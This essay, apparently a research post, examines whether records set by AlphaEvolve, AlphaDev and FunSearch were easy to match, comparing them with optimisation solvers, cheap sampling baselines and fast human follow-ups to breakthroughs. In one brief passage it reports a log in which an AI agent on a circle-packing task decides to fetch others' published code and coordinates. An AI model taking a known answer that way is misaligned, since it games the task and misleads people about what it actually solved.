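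The kissing problem, by contrast, shows none of the signs of neglect. It asks how many unit spheres can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping, and Newton discussed the three-dimensional case in 1694. AlphaEvolve raised the best known count in 11 dimensions by one sphere, from 592 to 593, while the best proved upper limit is 868. Researchers had improved the known bounds in and around this dimension only a few years before.

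### What AlphaEvolve did on 67 problems

These three cases could be unrepresentative. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) reports on all 67 problems they gave AlphaEvolve, including those they tried only briefly. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. The companion problem shows that a record can be out of date, so 23 may be a little high.

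The improvements tend to lie away from the best-known questions. In a blog post about the paper (2025), Tao writes that on famous conjectures AlphaEvolve generally found the examples already believed to be the best possible and disproved no major conjecture, though it produced some modest new observations on less-studied variants. Its results on the Heilbronn problem show the same pattern on a small scale. The problem is to place n points in a shape so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve improved the records for 11 points in an equilateral triangle and for 13 and 14 points when the shape can be any convex region, but it beat none of the records for a square, which is the popular version.

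Some problems needed more than a scorer and computing time. One was to find a small difference basis, which is a set of integers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to n. Without help, AlphaEvolve could not beat the old bound of 2.6571 on the relevant constant, but it reached 2.6390 once the team gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical family. The Erdős discrepancy problem asks for a long sequence of plus and minus ones that stays balanced in a certain sense. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 unaided and 380 with a hint, while the known optimum is 1,160.

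In one experiment directly relevant to the pointing reading, the team asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in finite geometry, in a case where people already had a good construction. Without hints, it found only much weaker constructions. When the team repeated the experiment and told it only what size was possible, it immediately found constructions close to that size and eventually matched it. If merely knowing that a better answer exists helps people in the same way, a quick follow-up is poor evidence that they could have succeeded without that knowledge.

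AI has also quickly improved on people's results. For one inequality about convolutions, a way of combining a function with itself, AlphaEvolve raised the best lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then raised it to 0.901564 with a standard optimisation method. After seeing this, Georgiev's team let AlphaEvolve run for longer and got 0.961. If a quick improvement proved that the earlier result was shallow, Boyer and Li's bound would be shallow too, not just AlphaEvolve's first one.

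For a related inequality, the language model calls needed to beat the old record cost only a few dollars, which suggests that the record was easy to beat. But Damek Davis later tried a range of optimisation methods on AlphaEvolve's best result and could not improve it. Failed follow-ups like this get much less attention than successful ones, and an argument based only on the successes will make AI results look easier to beat than they are.

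Georgiev and colleagues' conclusions about which problems suit AlphaEvolve come close to the view that the problems were neglected. They say it does best when a smooth score lets it improve step by step. They also say it excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes time and effort. They think it is probably the wrong tool when progress needs a deep new insight. They report better results when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt.

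### Ernest Davis's doubts

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted the importance of AlphaEvolve's mathematics from the start. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), he granted that the range of problems and the practical gains at Google were impressive. But the extra kissing sphere narrows the range of possible values in 11 dimensions by only 0.36%, and he found the papers behind the previous record more interesting because their methods seemed more likely to lead to further results. He was equally unsure about AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme for 4-by-4 matrices, which uses complex numbers. Each complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the number of multiplications needed for matrices of real numbers could be anything from 50 to 144.

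Davis also complained about missing evidence. At that time, DeepMind had published the statements of only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve had set a record, leaving out more than 37 others. It had not said how much human time, how many attempts or how much computing the results took. Without these facts, nobody could tell whether AlphaEvolve was a strong method or had just made many attempts.

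The November paper answers much of this. It reports the failures, some costs, and a setup time of usually no more than a few hours per problem. The objection about complex numbers no longer applies either, since the later 48-multiplication scheme avoids them. But the success rate of about one in three is for problems that mathematicians chose, most of which they could restate as the search for a good numerical bound, so it isn't a reason to expect the same rate in mathematics generally.

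Davis's doubt about significance is harder to answer. The paper largely concedes it for individual results and instead defends the work on its scale. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that an expert working for a few months might have obtained any one of the results, whereas the team got comparable ones in a day or two, often in fields where they were not experts. This is a good defence of AlphaEvolve as a research tool, but making it means giving up the claim that the individual discoveries were deep.

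### How long would the gain have waited?

Gómez-Serrano's estimate of a few months covers only the effort. The counterfactual lead also includes the time until some expert decides to make that effort, which can be much longer on a neglected problem. Gerbicz's first search would have worked any day after the 2007 paper came out, but nobody ran it for 18 years. Stronger evidence that the problem was neglected therefore leaves less reason to think that people were about to solve it.

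AlphaEvolve's result on the sums-and-differences problem may have been shallow and still years ahead of what people would have found, even though Gerbicz's paper came eight days after AlphaEvolve was announced. His abstract opens with the announcement, so he was not working independently of it. If interest in the problem had stayed as low as it was before May 2025, the next improvement could easily have taken years. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models are good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", work he called tedious and thankless for people.

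## Would an ordinary search program have done as well?

Ordinary search programs matched or beat several of the AI records. In 2025 a general-purpose optimisation program beat AlphaEvolve's results on packing circles and spacing points within weeks of their publication. A search on a laptop also improved on the sorting routines that AlphaDev, an earlier DeepMind system, found in 2023. The clearest exception is a combinatorial problem tackled by FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. DeepMind's researchers tried two conventional methods on it, and both did worse than FunSearch.

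### A general-purpose solver on AlphaEvolve's problems

One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to place 26 circles of any size in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635863. Zuse Institute Berlin, a mathematical research institute, says that "just weeks" later its researchers and the software company FICO beat that result with Xpress, FICO's commercial solver. FICO reports a sum of 2.635916 and lists improvements on three more of AlphaEvolve's records. The group extended the work in Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, and in a May 2026 follow-up, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*.

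| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.635863 | 2.635916 |
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle of perimeter 4, sum of radii | Higher | 2.36583213 | 2.36583237 |
| 16 points in the plane, squared ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.889266 | 12.889247 |
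| 14 points in space, same ratio | Lower | 4.165850 | 4.165784 |
| 11 unit hexagons in a hexagon, side length | Lower | 3.93010 | 3.92451 |
| 12 unit hexagons in a hexagon, side length | Lower | 3.94192 | 3.94165 |

To use such a solver, people describe the problem and leave the method to the program. Each circle has a centre (x, y) and a radius r, so 26 circles give 78 unknowns. A circle stays inside the square if x and y both lie between r and 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if

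(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²,

and there are 325 pairs. With the instruction to maximise the sum of the radii, that is the whole description. FICO's team had to change only five lines to get the rectangle version.

The solver then looks for good packings, for instance by starting from many random arrangements and adjusting each until no small change helps. It also tries to rule out better ones by a method called branch and bound. It takes a range of values for each unknown and replaces the difficult conditions with looser ones that it can handle exactly, which gives an optimistic estimate of the best packing in that range. If even this estimate is no better than the best packing found so far, the solver discards the range. Otherwise it splits the range in two and repeats the process on each part.

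For example, suppose a distance d lies between 0 and 1 and must satisfy d² ≥ 0.25, which means d ≥ 0.5. The solver replaces the curve d² with the straight line between its endpoints, which is d. The condition becomes d ≥ 0.25, which wrongly admits values between 0.25 and 0.5. After a split at 0.5, the line over the lower half is 0.5d, and the condition 0.5d ≥ 0.25 gives d ≥ 0.5, which is exact. One split is enough here, but with 78 unknowns the number of splits becomes unmanageable. FICO presents proof of optimality as the fundamental difference between Xpress and AlphaEvolve, but nobody has such a proof for these packings. For 32 circles, a simple comparison of areas gives an upper limit of 3.19 on the sum of the radii, which is 8.6% above the solver's packing.

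The searches needed little computing time. Berthold and colleagues report that the hexagon packings often took minutes on default settings. In the follow-up they typically allowed a little over four hours per run on a single processor thread. The solver took about three seconds on average to come within 1% of the known record for circles in a square, but that is weak evidence of how long a new record would take, since AlphaEvolve had improved the 26-circle record by only 0.07%.

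Describing the problem took more human skill for some shapes than for others. The circle problems needed only textbook definitions. Hexagons can rotate, so Berthold and colleagues used the Farkas lemma, a 1902 result about systems of inequalities, to state that two of them do not overlap. They think anyone with a graduate education in optimisation could apply it. Small choices in the description also mattered. The group added a logically unnecessary condition on the distance between centres, and leaving it out gave worse packings on 187 of 750 test problems and better ones on only four. AlphaEvolve also depends on people for its scorer and problem statement.

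FICO and Zuse Institute Berlin both develop solvers, which gives them an interest in the outcome. The numbers can still be trusted, because the group checked them with DeepMind's own code and the institute published the coordinates of the 2025 solutions. The choice of problems is more open to doubt. The group picked types that suit a short description, and they say the kissing problem does not.

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, later beat the solver's result for 26 circles, reaching 2.635983 according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). Berthold and colleagues point out that in OpenEvolve, another open-source imitation, the language model ended up writing a program that calls a standard optimisation routine. In that case the AI's contribution was to set up an ordinary search.

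### What twenty dollars of sampling can do

Another test keeps the language model but removes the search system around it. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tried two baselines on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 on each method for each problem. The first sampled 2,000 separate programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the best result. The second worked in rounds of 20 programs, and each new prompt included three randomly chosen programs from the previous round that had run without errors. Neither baseline favoured high-scoring programs during the search, though doing so is the central feature of AlphaEvolve.

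| Problem | Better is | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Separate samples | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 26 circles | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn problem, 11 points | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
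| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 438 | 438 |

Sampling in rounds matched or beat AlphaEvolve on the first four problems. On the other five, it did not even reach the record that people had set before AlphaEvolve. The average hides this split. One reason for failure is visible in the kissing number problem, where language models asked for a large arrangement of spheres tend to build one from scratch instead of extending a known construction.

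If a $20 method reaches a record, we know the record can be reached cheaply, but if it fails, another cheap method may still work. In the sums-and-differences problem, both baselines stayed below 1.13, although Gerbicz's one-second search had reached 1.163.

The experiment reused AlphaEvolve's problems after its results were public. But the model's training data ended in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve appeared, so the model could not have memorised the new answers, and the circle-packing prompt did not include a target score. The results are evidence against the need for AlphaEvolve's elaborate evolutionary search, but they do not show that people could have managed without AI, because both baselines still relied on a powerful language model. *EvoX* (2026) notes that DeepMind has not published how many iterations AlphaEvolve used, so we also cannot tell how much less computation the baselines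 needed.

How people stated a problem sometimes mattered more than how a program searched. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the other methods adjusted the same few coefficients of a formula and lowered the bound by 0.0002. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more coefficients and rescaled the formula to keep the calculation stable. With these changes, the two baselines and ShinkaEvolve all lowered the bound to 0.3482, a further drop of 0.0039.

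### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev searched for short programs in assembly language, the instructions that a processor carries out. Large sorting programs constantly call such routines to put a few numbers in order. For three numbers, the human benchmark had 18 instructions and AlphaDev's routine had 17. In each, six instructions only load the numbers from memory and store them again, so the sorting itself went from 12 instructions to 11.

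The usual way to sort three numbers takes three steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A step needs four instructions: a copy that keeps a number from being lost, a comparison, and two moves that depend on the result. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, print a version that takes 11 instructions instead of 12. It first orders two of the numbers, a and c, then compares the third, b, with the larger of them. That second step leaves a spare copy of b, which the third step can use instead of making its own.

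DeepMind's researchers stated that no shorter program existed for three numbers. They based this on a brute-force search through roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days. A month after the announcement, Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gave two counterexamples:

| Routine for three numbers | Instructions | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 18 | Three compare-and-swap steps |
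| AlphaDev | 17 | As above, with one copy fewer |
| Neri, first routine | 15 | Looks up each number's final position in a table |
| Neri, second routine | 14 | Repeats some instructions in a loop |

Neri refuted DeepMind's statement as written, but did so with kinds of instruction that AlphaDev's search did not include. With only the kinds AlphaDev had, its 11 sorting instructions are the minimum, as Ullrich and Hack also found.

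A shorter routine isn't necessarily faster. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, and AlphaDev's routine took 6% to 29% longer than this version in tests with different compilers and processors. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) describes one handwritten routine that was both shorter and faster, but the shorter routine and the faster one were separate programs. Neri does not claim that the faster one is original and thinks somebody had very likely written it before. If so, DeepMind compared AlphaDev with a weak benchmark.

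Ullrich and Hack replaced AlphaDev's machine learning with a classical method, A* search. Their program builds routines one instruction at a time and runs each unfinished routine on every possible ordering of the input (six for three numbers). It extends the most promising routines first. It drops any that have permanently overwritten a number, that cannot finish within the permitted length, or that have the same effect as one it has already seen. On an ordinary laptop, it ran about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev, which had needed hours on several of Google's specialised AI chips. For three numbers, the program could list every shortest routine and time them all. For four, it found a routine faster than the best known and proved that no routine for four numbers has fewer than 20 instructions.

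This is good evidence that AlphaDev's results did not need machine learning, but weaker evidence that they were easy to find in 2023. Ullrich and Hack designed their search after AlphaDev's success and had to invent new ways to prune it. They also tested a wide range of existing methods, including constraint programming and random search, and none could produce a sorting routine for more than three numbers, while AlphaDev had produced routines for four and five.

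### FunSearch's bin-packing rule and its harder problem

FunSearch, which DeepMind published in December 2023, used a language model to rewrite a short function many times and kept the versions that scored best. One task was online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately. The aim is to use few bins. A standard rule called best fit puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

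In the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues report tests on items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve. On average, FunSearch's rules used 0.44% more bins than a lower limit on the number needed, while best fit used 3.90% more. The gap between them was smaller on a standard set of test problems, for which *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) reports 5.30% for FunSearch and 5.81% for best fit.

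Herrmann and Pallez (2025) analyzed the rules in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. One rule, for items of size 20 to 100 in bins of capacity 150, is written as a list of 11 conditions but is simple in practice. If some bin would have at most 7 units left after taking the item, the rule uses the tightest such bin. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. This avoids gaps of 8 to 21 units, most of which no later item could fill. Best fit would put an item of size 60 into a bin with 75 units free and waste the remaining 15.

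Herrmann and Pallez used this to build a rule with two adjustable numbers that is simpler than FunSearch's, performs better and works on a wider range of problems. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) had already compared five AI-generated rules with hand-designed ones on a large set of benchmarks, and many of the AI rules did poorly outside narrow groups of problems. The original comparison also favored FunSearch, which could adapt its rules to the distribution of item sizes, while best fit ignores it. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on these distributions, so FunSearch had beaten general-purpose rules on a problem that no specialist had tried.

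That fits the neglect reading well. But Herrmann and Pallez found their simpler rule by studying FunSearch's, so their work does not show that people would have found it unprompted. Still, the principle of not leaving a gap smaller than the smallest item is elementary.

FunSearch's results were different for admissible sets, which are collections of vectors that mathematicians use to prove lower bounds in the cap set problem in combinatorics. The team compared FunSearch with rival methods on sets of up to 3,003 vectors, and FunSearch found a complete set of all 3,003 vectors in two of five runs. Each run involved about two million programs, and the team estimated that reproducing a run would cost $800 to $1,400.

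The team replaced the language model with random code edits and adjusted the types of edit so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. After more than 50 million programs, this version was still at least 240 vectors short. The team also tried a SAT solver, a standard program for satisfying logical conditions. They ran 1,024 copies for at least 50 hours each, with extra constraints that specialists had worked out by hand. The solver failed to find either this set or a smaller one with 792 vectors, which FunSearch had found without such help. For the larger set, though, FunSearch needed a symmetry that people had noticed in its earlier solutions.

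DeepMind ran these comparisons itself, and a specialist might have built a stronger competing program. Still, of all the tests here, they give the best reason to think that the language model did something a simple program could not. The evolutionary search also mattered, since FunSearch never found the full set without it. In 2026, Gideoni and colleagues saw much less benefit from this kind of search, but they used different problems and a far stronger model, which may depend less on the search around it.

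### How much does a known target help?

People built most of these rivals after the AI result had appeared, so they knew that a better answer existed and how good it was. Defenders of the AI systems can fairly reply that this made the task easier, because a searcher who has seen a better score knows not to stop too soon. In a log from *EvoDuet* (2026), an AI agent working on the 26 circles had reached 2.6284 when it noted that others had reported about 2.636 and decided to look for their code and coordinates.

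A target can also reduce the computation a search needs. Ullrich and Hack's program drops every unfinished routine that cannot be completed within a length limit, so anyone who knows that 11 instructions are enough can set the limit there and skip all longer routines. Similarly, a good known packing lets a branch-and-bound solver discard more ranges early.

There is little direct evidence on the size of the effect. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing with its usual prompt, which includes the best known score and advice on method, and it reached its best packing in all three runs. With a bare prompt, it did so in one of three runs. The sample is very small, and the advice may have helped more than the score. The usual prompt made both sampling baselines perform worse.

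The objection is weak for the packing solver. The problem description given to Xpress contains no target, so the program could have run the same way before AlphaEvolve existed. Berthold and colleagues also improved records that no AI system had shown could be improved. They packed 11 cubes into a smaller cube than the 1998 record. They also fitted nine unit circles into an ellipse about 1% smaller than the best known, on a list that had had no new entry since 2007. The solver needed less than a minute for its ellipse packings. They knew the old records but had no reason to think anyone could beat them.

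The group describes AlphaEvolve as a strong trigger for the project, which began with AlphaEvolve's circle-packing problem and grew because the first results were encouraging. The solver could have set these records without AlphaEvolve's answers, but the group might not have tried without the publicity.

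## How quickly are breakthroughs made by people improved?

People often improve on each other's breakthroughs within weeks. In May 2013, Yitang Zhang announced a celebrated theorem in number theory, and a week later a comment on a mathematics forum improved its main bound. Other breakthroughs have gone unimproved for a decade or more. A quick follow-up can count against an AI result only if deep results by people rarely attract one so soon. Several well-documented cases since 2002 suggest that they often do.

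### From 70,000,000 to 246

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2. Before 2013, nobody had proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some fixed limit, however large. Zhang proved it for a limit of 70,000,000.

The proof uses patterns of whole numbers such as (0, 2, 6). Adding the same number to every member gives a shifted copy, such as (5, 7, 11) or (11, 13, 17). A pattern is admissible if, for every prime p, its members leave out at least one possible remainder when divided by p. The pattern (0, 2, 4) fails because its members leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 when divided by 3, so every shifted copy contains a multiple of 3. Zhang showed that for any admissible pattern with 3,500,000 members, infinitely many shifted copies contain at least two primes. Those primes are no further apart than the width of the pattern, and Zhang used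 one with a width below 70,000,000. Anyone who found a narrower admissible pattern with the same number of members could therefore lower the bound without changing the hard part of the proof.

Members of an online collaboration, writing as Polymath (2014), in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, trace how the bound fell:

| Time after Zhang's announcement | Bound | Found by |
|---|---|---|
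| 1 week | 63,374,611 | Mark Lewko, in a forum comment |
| 2 weeks | 59,874,594 | Trudgian, in a short preprint |
| A few days later | 59,470,640 | Scott Morrison, with some help from a computer |
| Summer 2013 | 4,680 | The collaboration |
| 5 months | 600 | James Maynard |
| 1 year | 246 | The collaboration, now including Maynard |

The first improvements to Zhang's bound needed only the first two pages of his paper. Terence Tao, who hosted much of the project, recalls that ten minutes of work gave someone a chance to hold the world record, however briefly. Zhang's bound of 70,000,000 and the bound of 63,374,611 that replaced it each lasted a week, although the first came from a major theorem and the second from a small adjustment.

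Reaching 4,680 took far more work. The participants read the whole paper and cut the number of members a pattern needs from 3,500,000 to 632. Granville (2014), in *Primes in intervals of bounded length*, credits them with making Zhang's techniques more powerful and much simpler.

Maynard's bound of 600 does not use Zhang's ideas at all, as *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes* (2014) points out. Maynard had worked on closely related problems as a graduate student and found the proof when he returned to ideas from several months earlier. Tao was reaching similar conclusions independently. If Maynard would have returned to those ideas without the excitement over Zhang's theorem, Zhang was only about five months ahead. That would not make the theorem shallow, because it settled a question that specialists had tried and failed to answer.

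### Primality, cap sets and sensitivity

In August 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the first method for recognising prime numbers that is always right, uses no randomness, depends on no unproved conjecture and takes time bounded by a power of the number's length. They proved a bound of about L¹², where L is the number of digits. Bernstein's *Distinguishing prime numbers from composite numbers* dates a variant by Hendrik Lenstra with exponent 8 to the same month. By March 2003, Lenstra and Carl Pomerance had reduced the exponent to 6. Doubling the number of digits multiplies the first bound by 4,096 and the last by 64.

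Lenstra and Pomerance (2019) explain where there was room for improvement in *Primality testing with Gaussian periods*, the journal version of their work. The test does its arithmetic in an auxiliary number system of size d and takes time about d^(3/2) × L³. For the test to be reliable, d must be at least about L², and a d of that size would give a running time of about L⁶. The hard part is proving that a suitable system that small always exists. An improved version of the original analysis gave an exponent of 10.5, which corresponds to d = L⁵. Lenstra and Pomerance allowed a wider choice of systems, which let them always find one with d close to L². They kept the overall plan of the 2002 algorithm, and they think that getting the exponent below 6 would take a fundamentally new idea.

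The cap set problem asks how many points one can choose in n dimensions so that no three lie on a line, when every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. On 5 May 2016, Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach solved a related problem in which each coordinate has four possible values. Within ten days, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had each adapted the method to cap sets. In *Asymptotic upper bounds on progression-free sets in Z_pⁿ* (2016), Gijswijt reports that he learned while submitting the paper that Ellenberg had proved a similar result three days earlier. Their joint paper, *On large subsets of F_qⁿ with no three-term arithmetic progression* (2016), shows that a cap set has fewer than about 2.756ⁿ of the 3ⁿ points. In 200 dimensions, this lowers the limit on a cap set's size from about 0.5% of all points to 0.0000043%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Simple Set Game Proof Stuns Mathematicians*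 (2016).

Croot, Lev and Pach (2024) acknowledge in *Past and future of the cap set problem* that the follow-up was also simpler than the original. Yet Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that until a few weeks before, he had thought this kind of method would not work on cap sets.

Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, posted on 1 July 2019, left almost nothing to strengthen, so people simplified it instead. The conjecture dates from 1989 and concerns ways of measuring the complexity of a yes-or-no function of n bits. Earlier work had reduced it to a question about strings of n bits, where two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. Huang showed that any set with more than half of the 2ⁿ strings includes a string with at least √n neighbours in the set. Exactly half is not enough, because half of the strings have an even number of 1s, and no two of these are neighbours.

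Huang's argument is short. He assigns a number to each string, then replaces every number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, some of them with a minus sign. He found a pattern of signs for which doing this twice multiplies every number by n. The assignments for which doing it once multiplies every number by √n form a subspace with half the dimensions of the space of all assignments. The assignments that are zero outside the chosen set form a subspace with more than half the dimensions, so some nonzero assignment belongs to both. Some string has the largest number in this assignment, ignoring signs. That number times √n is a signed sum of the string's neighbours' numbers, and only neighbours in the set contribute. None of them has a larger number, so the string must have at least √n neighbours in the set.

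Within days, Shalev Ben-David suggested replacing the theorem about matrices that Huang had cited with a count of dimensions. He did so in a comment on the blog post *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, in which Aaronson had just written that it was hard to imagine a simpler proof. According to spinorssuck, in *The Sensitivity Conjecture*, the comment inspired a version by Donald Knuth. Jukna (2020), in *Sensitivity conjecture (Problem 14.16) solved*, says that Knuth's version fits on one page. By 2 August, rwbarton (2019) was rewriting Knuth's proof in another form. In the same month as Huang's preprint, Mathews (2019), in *The sensitivity conjecture, induced subgraphs of cubes, and Clifford algebras*, proved a more general version with weights. Huang had been working on the problem, on and off, since November 2012.

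### Records that stood for decades

People were much slower to improve on breakthroughs in fast matrix multiplication. *Fast Feasible and Unfeasible Matrix Multiplication* (2018) lists the records for the exponent ω. Strassen's record of 2.8074 lasted from 1969 to 1978, when the record fell to 2.7962. People then broke it four times in 1979 alone. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.3755 in 1986, and nobody improved on that until 2010.

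Coppersmith and Winograd found their algorithm by analysing the second power of an algebraic object, and they raised the question of higher powers in their paper. According to *Improved Rectangular Matrix Multiplication using Powers of the Coppersmith-Winograd Tensor* (2017), more than twenty years passed before anyone showed that the fourth power helps. Alman and Li (2026) give 2.371339 as the best bound at the time of their paper, only about 0.004 below the 1986 value. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020) explains that every record since 1986 had applied the same method to the same family of objects, and that the version used for the 2020 record could never get below 2.3725.

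Coppersmith and Winograd had already extracted nearly everything their method could give, while Zhang had not tried to do so with his. How soon a follow-up appears depends heavily on how much room for improvement the first version leaves, which is weak evidence of how much insight that version took.

Progress on cap sets was also slow for a time. Roy Meshulam's 1995 bound of about 3ⁿ/n points stood until 2012, when it was improved only slightly. Experts cannot always tell when such a period will end. A 2020 record by Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask, for sets of whole numbers with no three evenly spaced members, "looked very stuck" to the mathematician Ben Green, according to Quanta Magazine's *Surprise Computer Science Proof Stuns Mathematicians* (2023). In February 2023 Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka far surpassed it, and Bloom and Sisask strengthened the new bound seven months later.

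### Why first versions leave room

The first person to prove a theorem usually has little reason to optimise it. Zhang wanted to show that some finite bound exists, and wrote in the paper that the result was not optimal. Likewise, the 2002 primality test only had to run in time bounded by some power of L. PrimePages' *Finding primes & proving primality* notes that many researchers later reduced the constants in the test's time analysis by a factor of at least 2,000,000.

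First proofs can also be hard to read, which leaves room for simplification. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls spending many hours as a student on a handwritten manuscript of a now classic result. He checked every step but gained no intuition for it. He also names theorems whose original proofs he gave up on fully understanding, and Irit Dinur later found a famous simpler proof of one of them. People wrote these original proofs, and Fortnow mentions them in reply to complaints that OpenAI's model writes badly.

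A published result also removes doubt about whether an approach is worth trying. Ellenberg needed less than ten days once somebody had shown that the method could work on a neighbouring problem. In Huang's case, all the ingredients had been available since the early 1990s. Ryan O'Donnell says in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematician Solves Computer Science Conjecture in Two Pages* (2019) that experts had written "long, complicated papers" to make the tiniest progress. Aaronson read and understood the proof in about half an hour. He guesses that finding it was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than understanding it, counting everyone's efforts. Someone who understands a new proof can look for shortcuts at once, with nearly all of that effort already done.

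Finally, a breakthrough can attract a surge of attention. The prime-gap discussion reached about fifty comments a day. Tao put aside a project that might have taken years, and Gergely Harcos joined after learning that his grant applications had failed. Andrew Sutherland, who specialized in a different area, noticed that the search for narrow patterns was a self-contained problem for a computer. Several participants said the work was hard to resist because they had a single number to push down. AI records often come with such a number too, as well as publicity from a company.

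A useful idea can go unused for years if no famous result draws attention to it. Zhang first thought in July 2012 of using a smoothed version of a standard technique, a step that was crucial to his proof. A preprint on that smoothed version had been online since February 2006, according to *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes*.

### How far should a quick follow-up change one's mind?

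Bayes' rule gives the probability that a result is shallow, given that a follow-up came fast:

P(shallow | fast) = P(fast | shallow) × P(shallow) / [P(fast | shallow) × P(shallow) + P(fast | deep) × P(deep)]

How strongly a fast follow-up suggests that a result was shallow depends on how often deep results also get one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 results are shallow and 100 are deep, and that 90 of the shallow ones get a fast follow-up. If 60 of the deep ones do too, 90 of the 150 fast follow-ups belong to shallow results, so learning that a follow-up was fast raises the probability that the result was shallow only from 50% to 60%. If just 10 of the deep ones do, 90 of the 100 fast follow-ups belong to shallow results, and the probability rises to 90%.

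The human cases give a rough idea:

| Result | Date | First follow-up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's exponent | 1969 | Lower exponent | 9 years |
| Coppersmith and Winograd's exponent | 1986 | Lower exponent | 24 years |
| Meshulam's cap set bound | 1995 | Slightly lower bound | 17 years |
| Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena's primality test | August 2002 | Lower exponent | Within the month |
| Zhang's prime gaps | May 2013 | Lower bound | 1 week |
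| Croot, Lev and Pach's method | May 2016 | Extension to cap sets | Under 10 days |
| Huang's sensitivity proof | July 2019 | Simpler proof | Days |
| Kelley and Meka's bound | February 2023 | Stronger bound | 7 months |

A follow-up came within a year in five of the eight cases, and within a month in four of those five. That rate is much closer to the 60% assumption than to the 10% one. Eight well-known cases are not a random sample, but the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise rate. If the true rate for deep results were 40%, a fast follow-up would raise the probability that a result is shallow from 50% to 69%. If the true rate were 80%, the probability would rise to 53%. The two oldest slow cases date from a time when papers circulated by post, so the rate today may be higher than the table suggests.

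One can object that these are the wrong cases to compare with. In Computational Complexity's *Alpha Tensor* (2022), Fortnow cited the 95-multiplication scheme and remarked that a small improvement often follows a breakthrough. A reader replied that if going from 96 to 95 was a small improvement, going from 98 to 96 was hardly a breakthrough. The reader had a point, because AlphaTensor's 5-by-5 scheme is less like Zhang's theorem than like the tweaks that followed the theorem within weeks, each of which somebody else soon surpassed. But the size of the step already shows that the scheme was a modest advance, and the fact that people improved it three days later adds almost nothing to that evidence.

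A fast follow-up is more telling if it makes no use of the new result. Lewko's comment relied on Zhang's theorem, Ellenberg and Gijswijt on the new method, and Ben-David on Huang's pattern of signs. Of the follow-ups in these cases, only Maynard's is known to have bypassed the original breakthrough, and it took five months and came from a specialist already close to the problem. If deep results almost never get such a follow-up within days, the 10% assumption is reasonable for follow-ups of this kind. Gerbicz's improvement on AlphaEvolve's sums-and-differences bound is of this kind, but the step from 96 to 95 multiplications is not.

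### Which follow-ups become news?

Reporters are more likely to cover a record that is broken within a week than one that stands, because it makes a better story. Suppose an AI system produces 100 results and people improve ten of them within a week. If the press covers all ten but only nine of the other 90, readers will hear of 19 results and believe that people quickly improved more than half, when the true rate is 10%.

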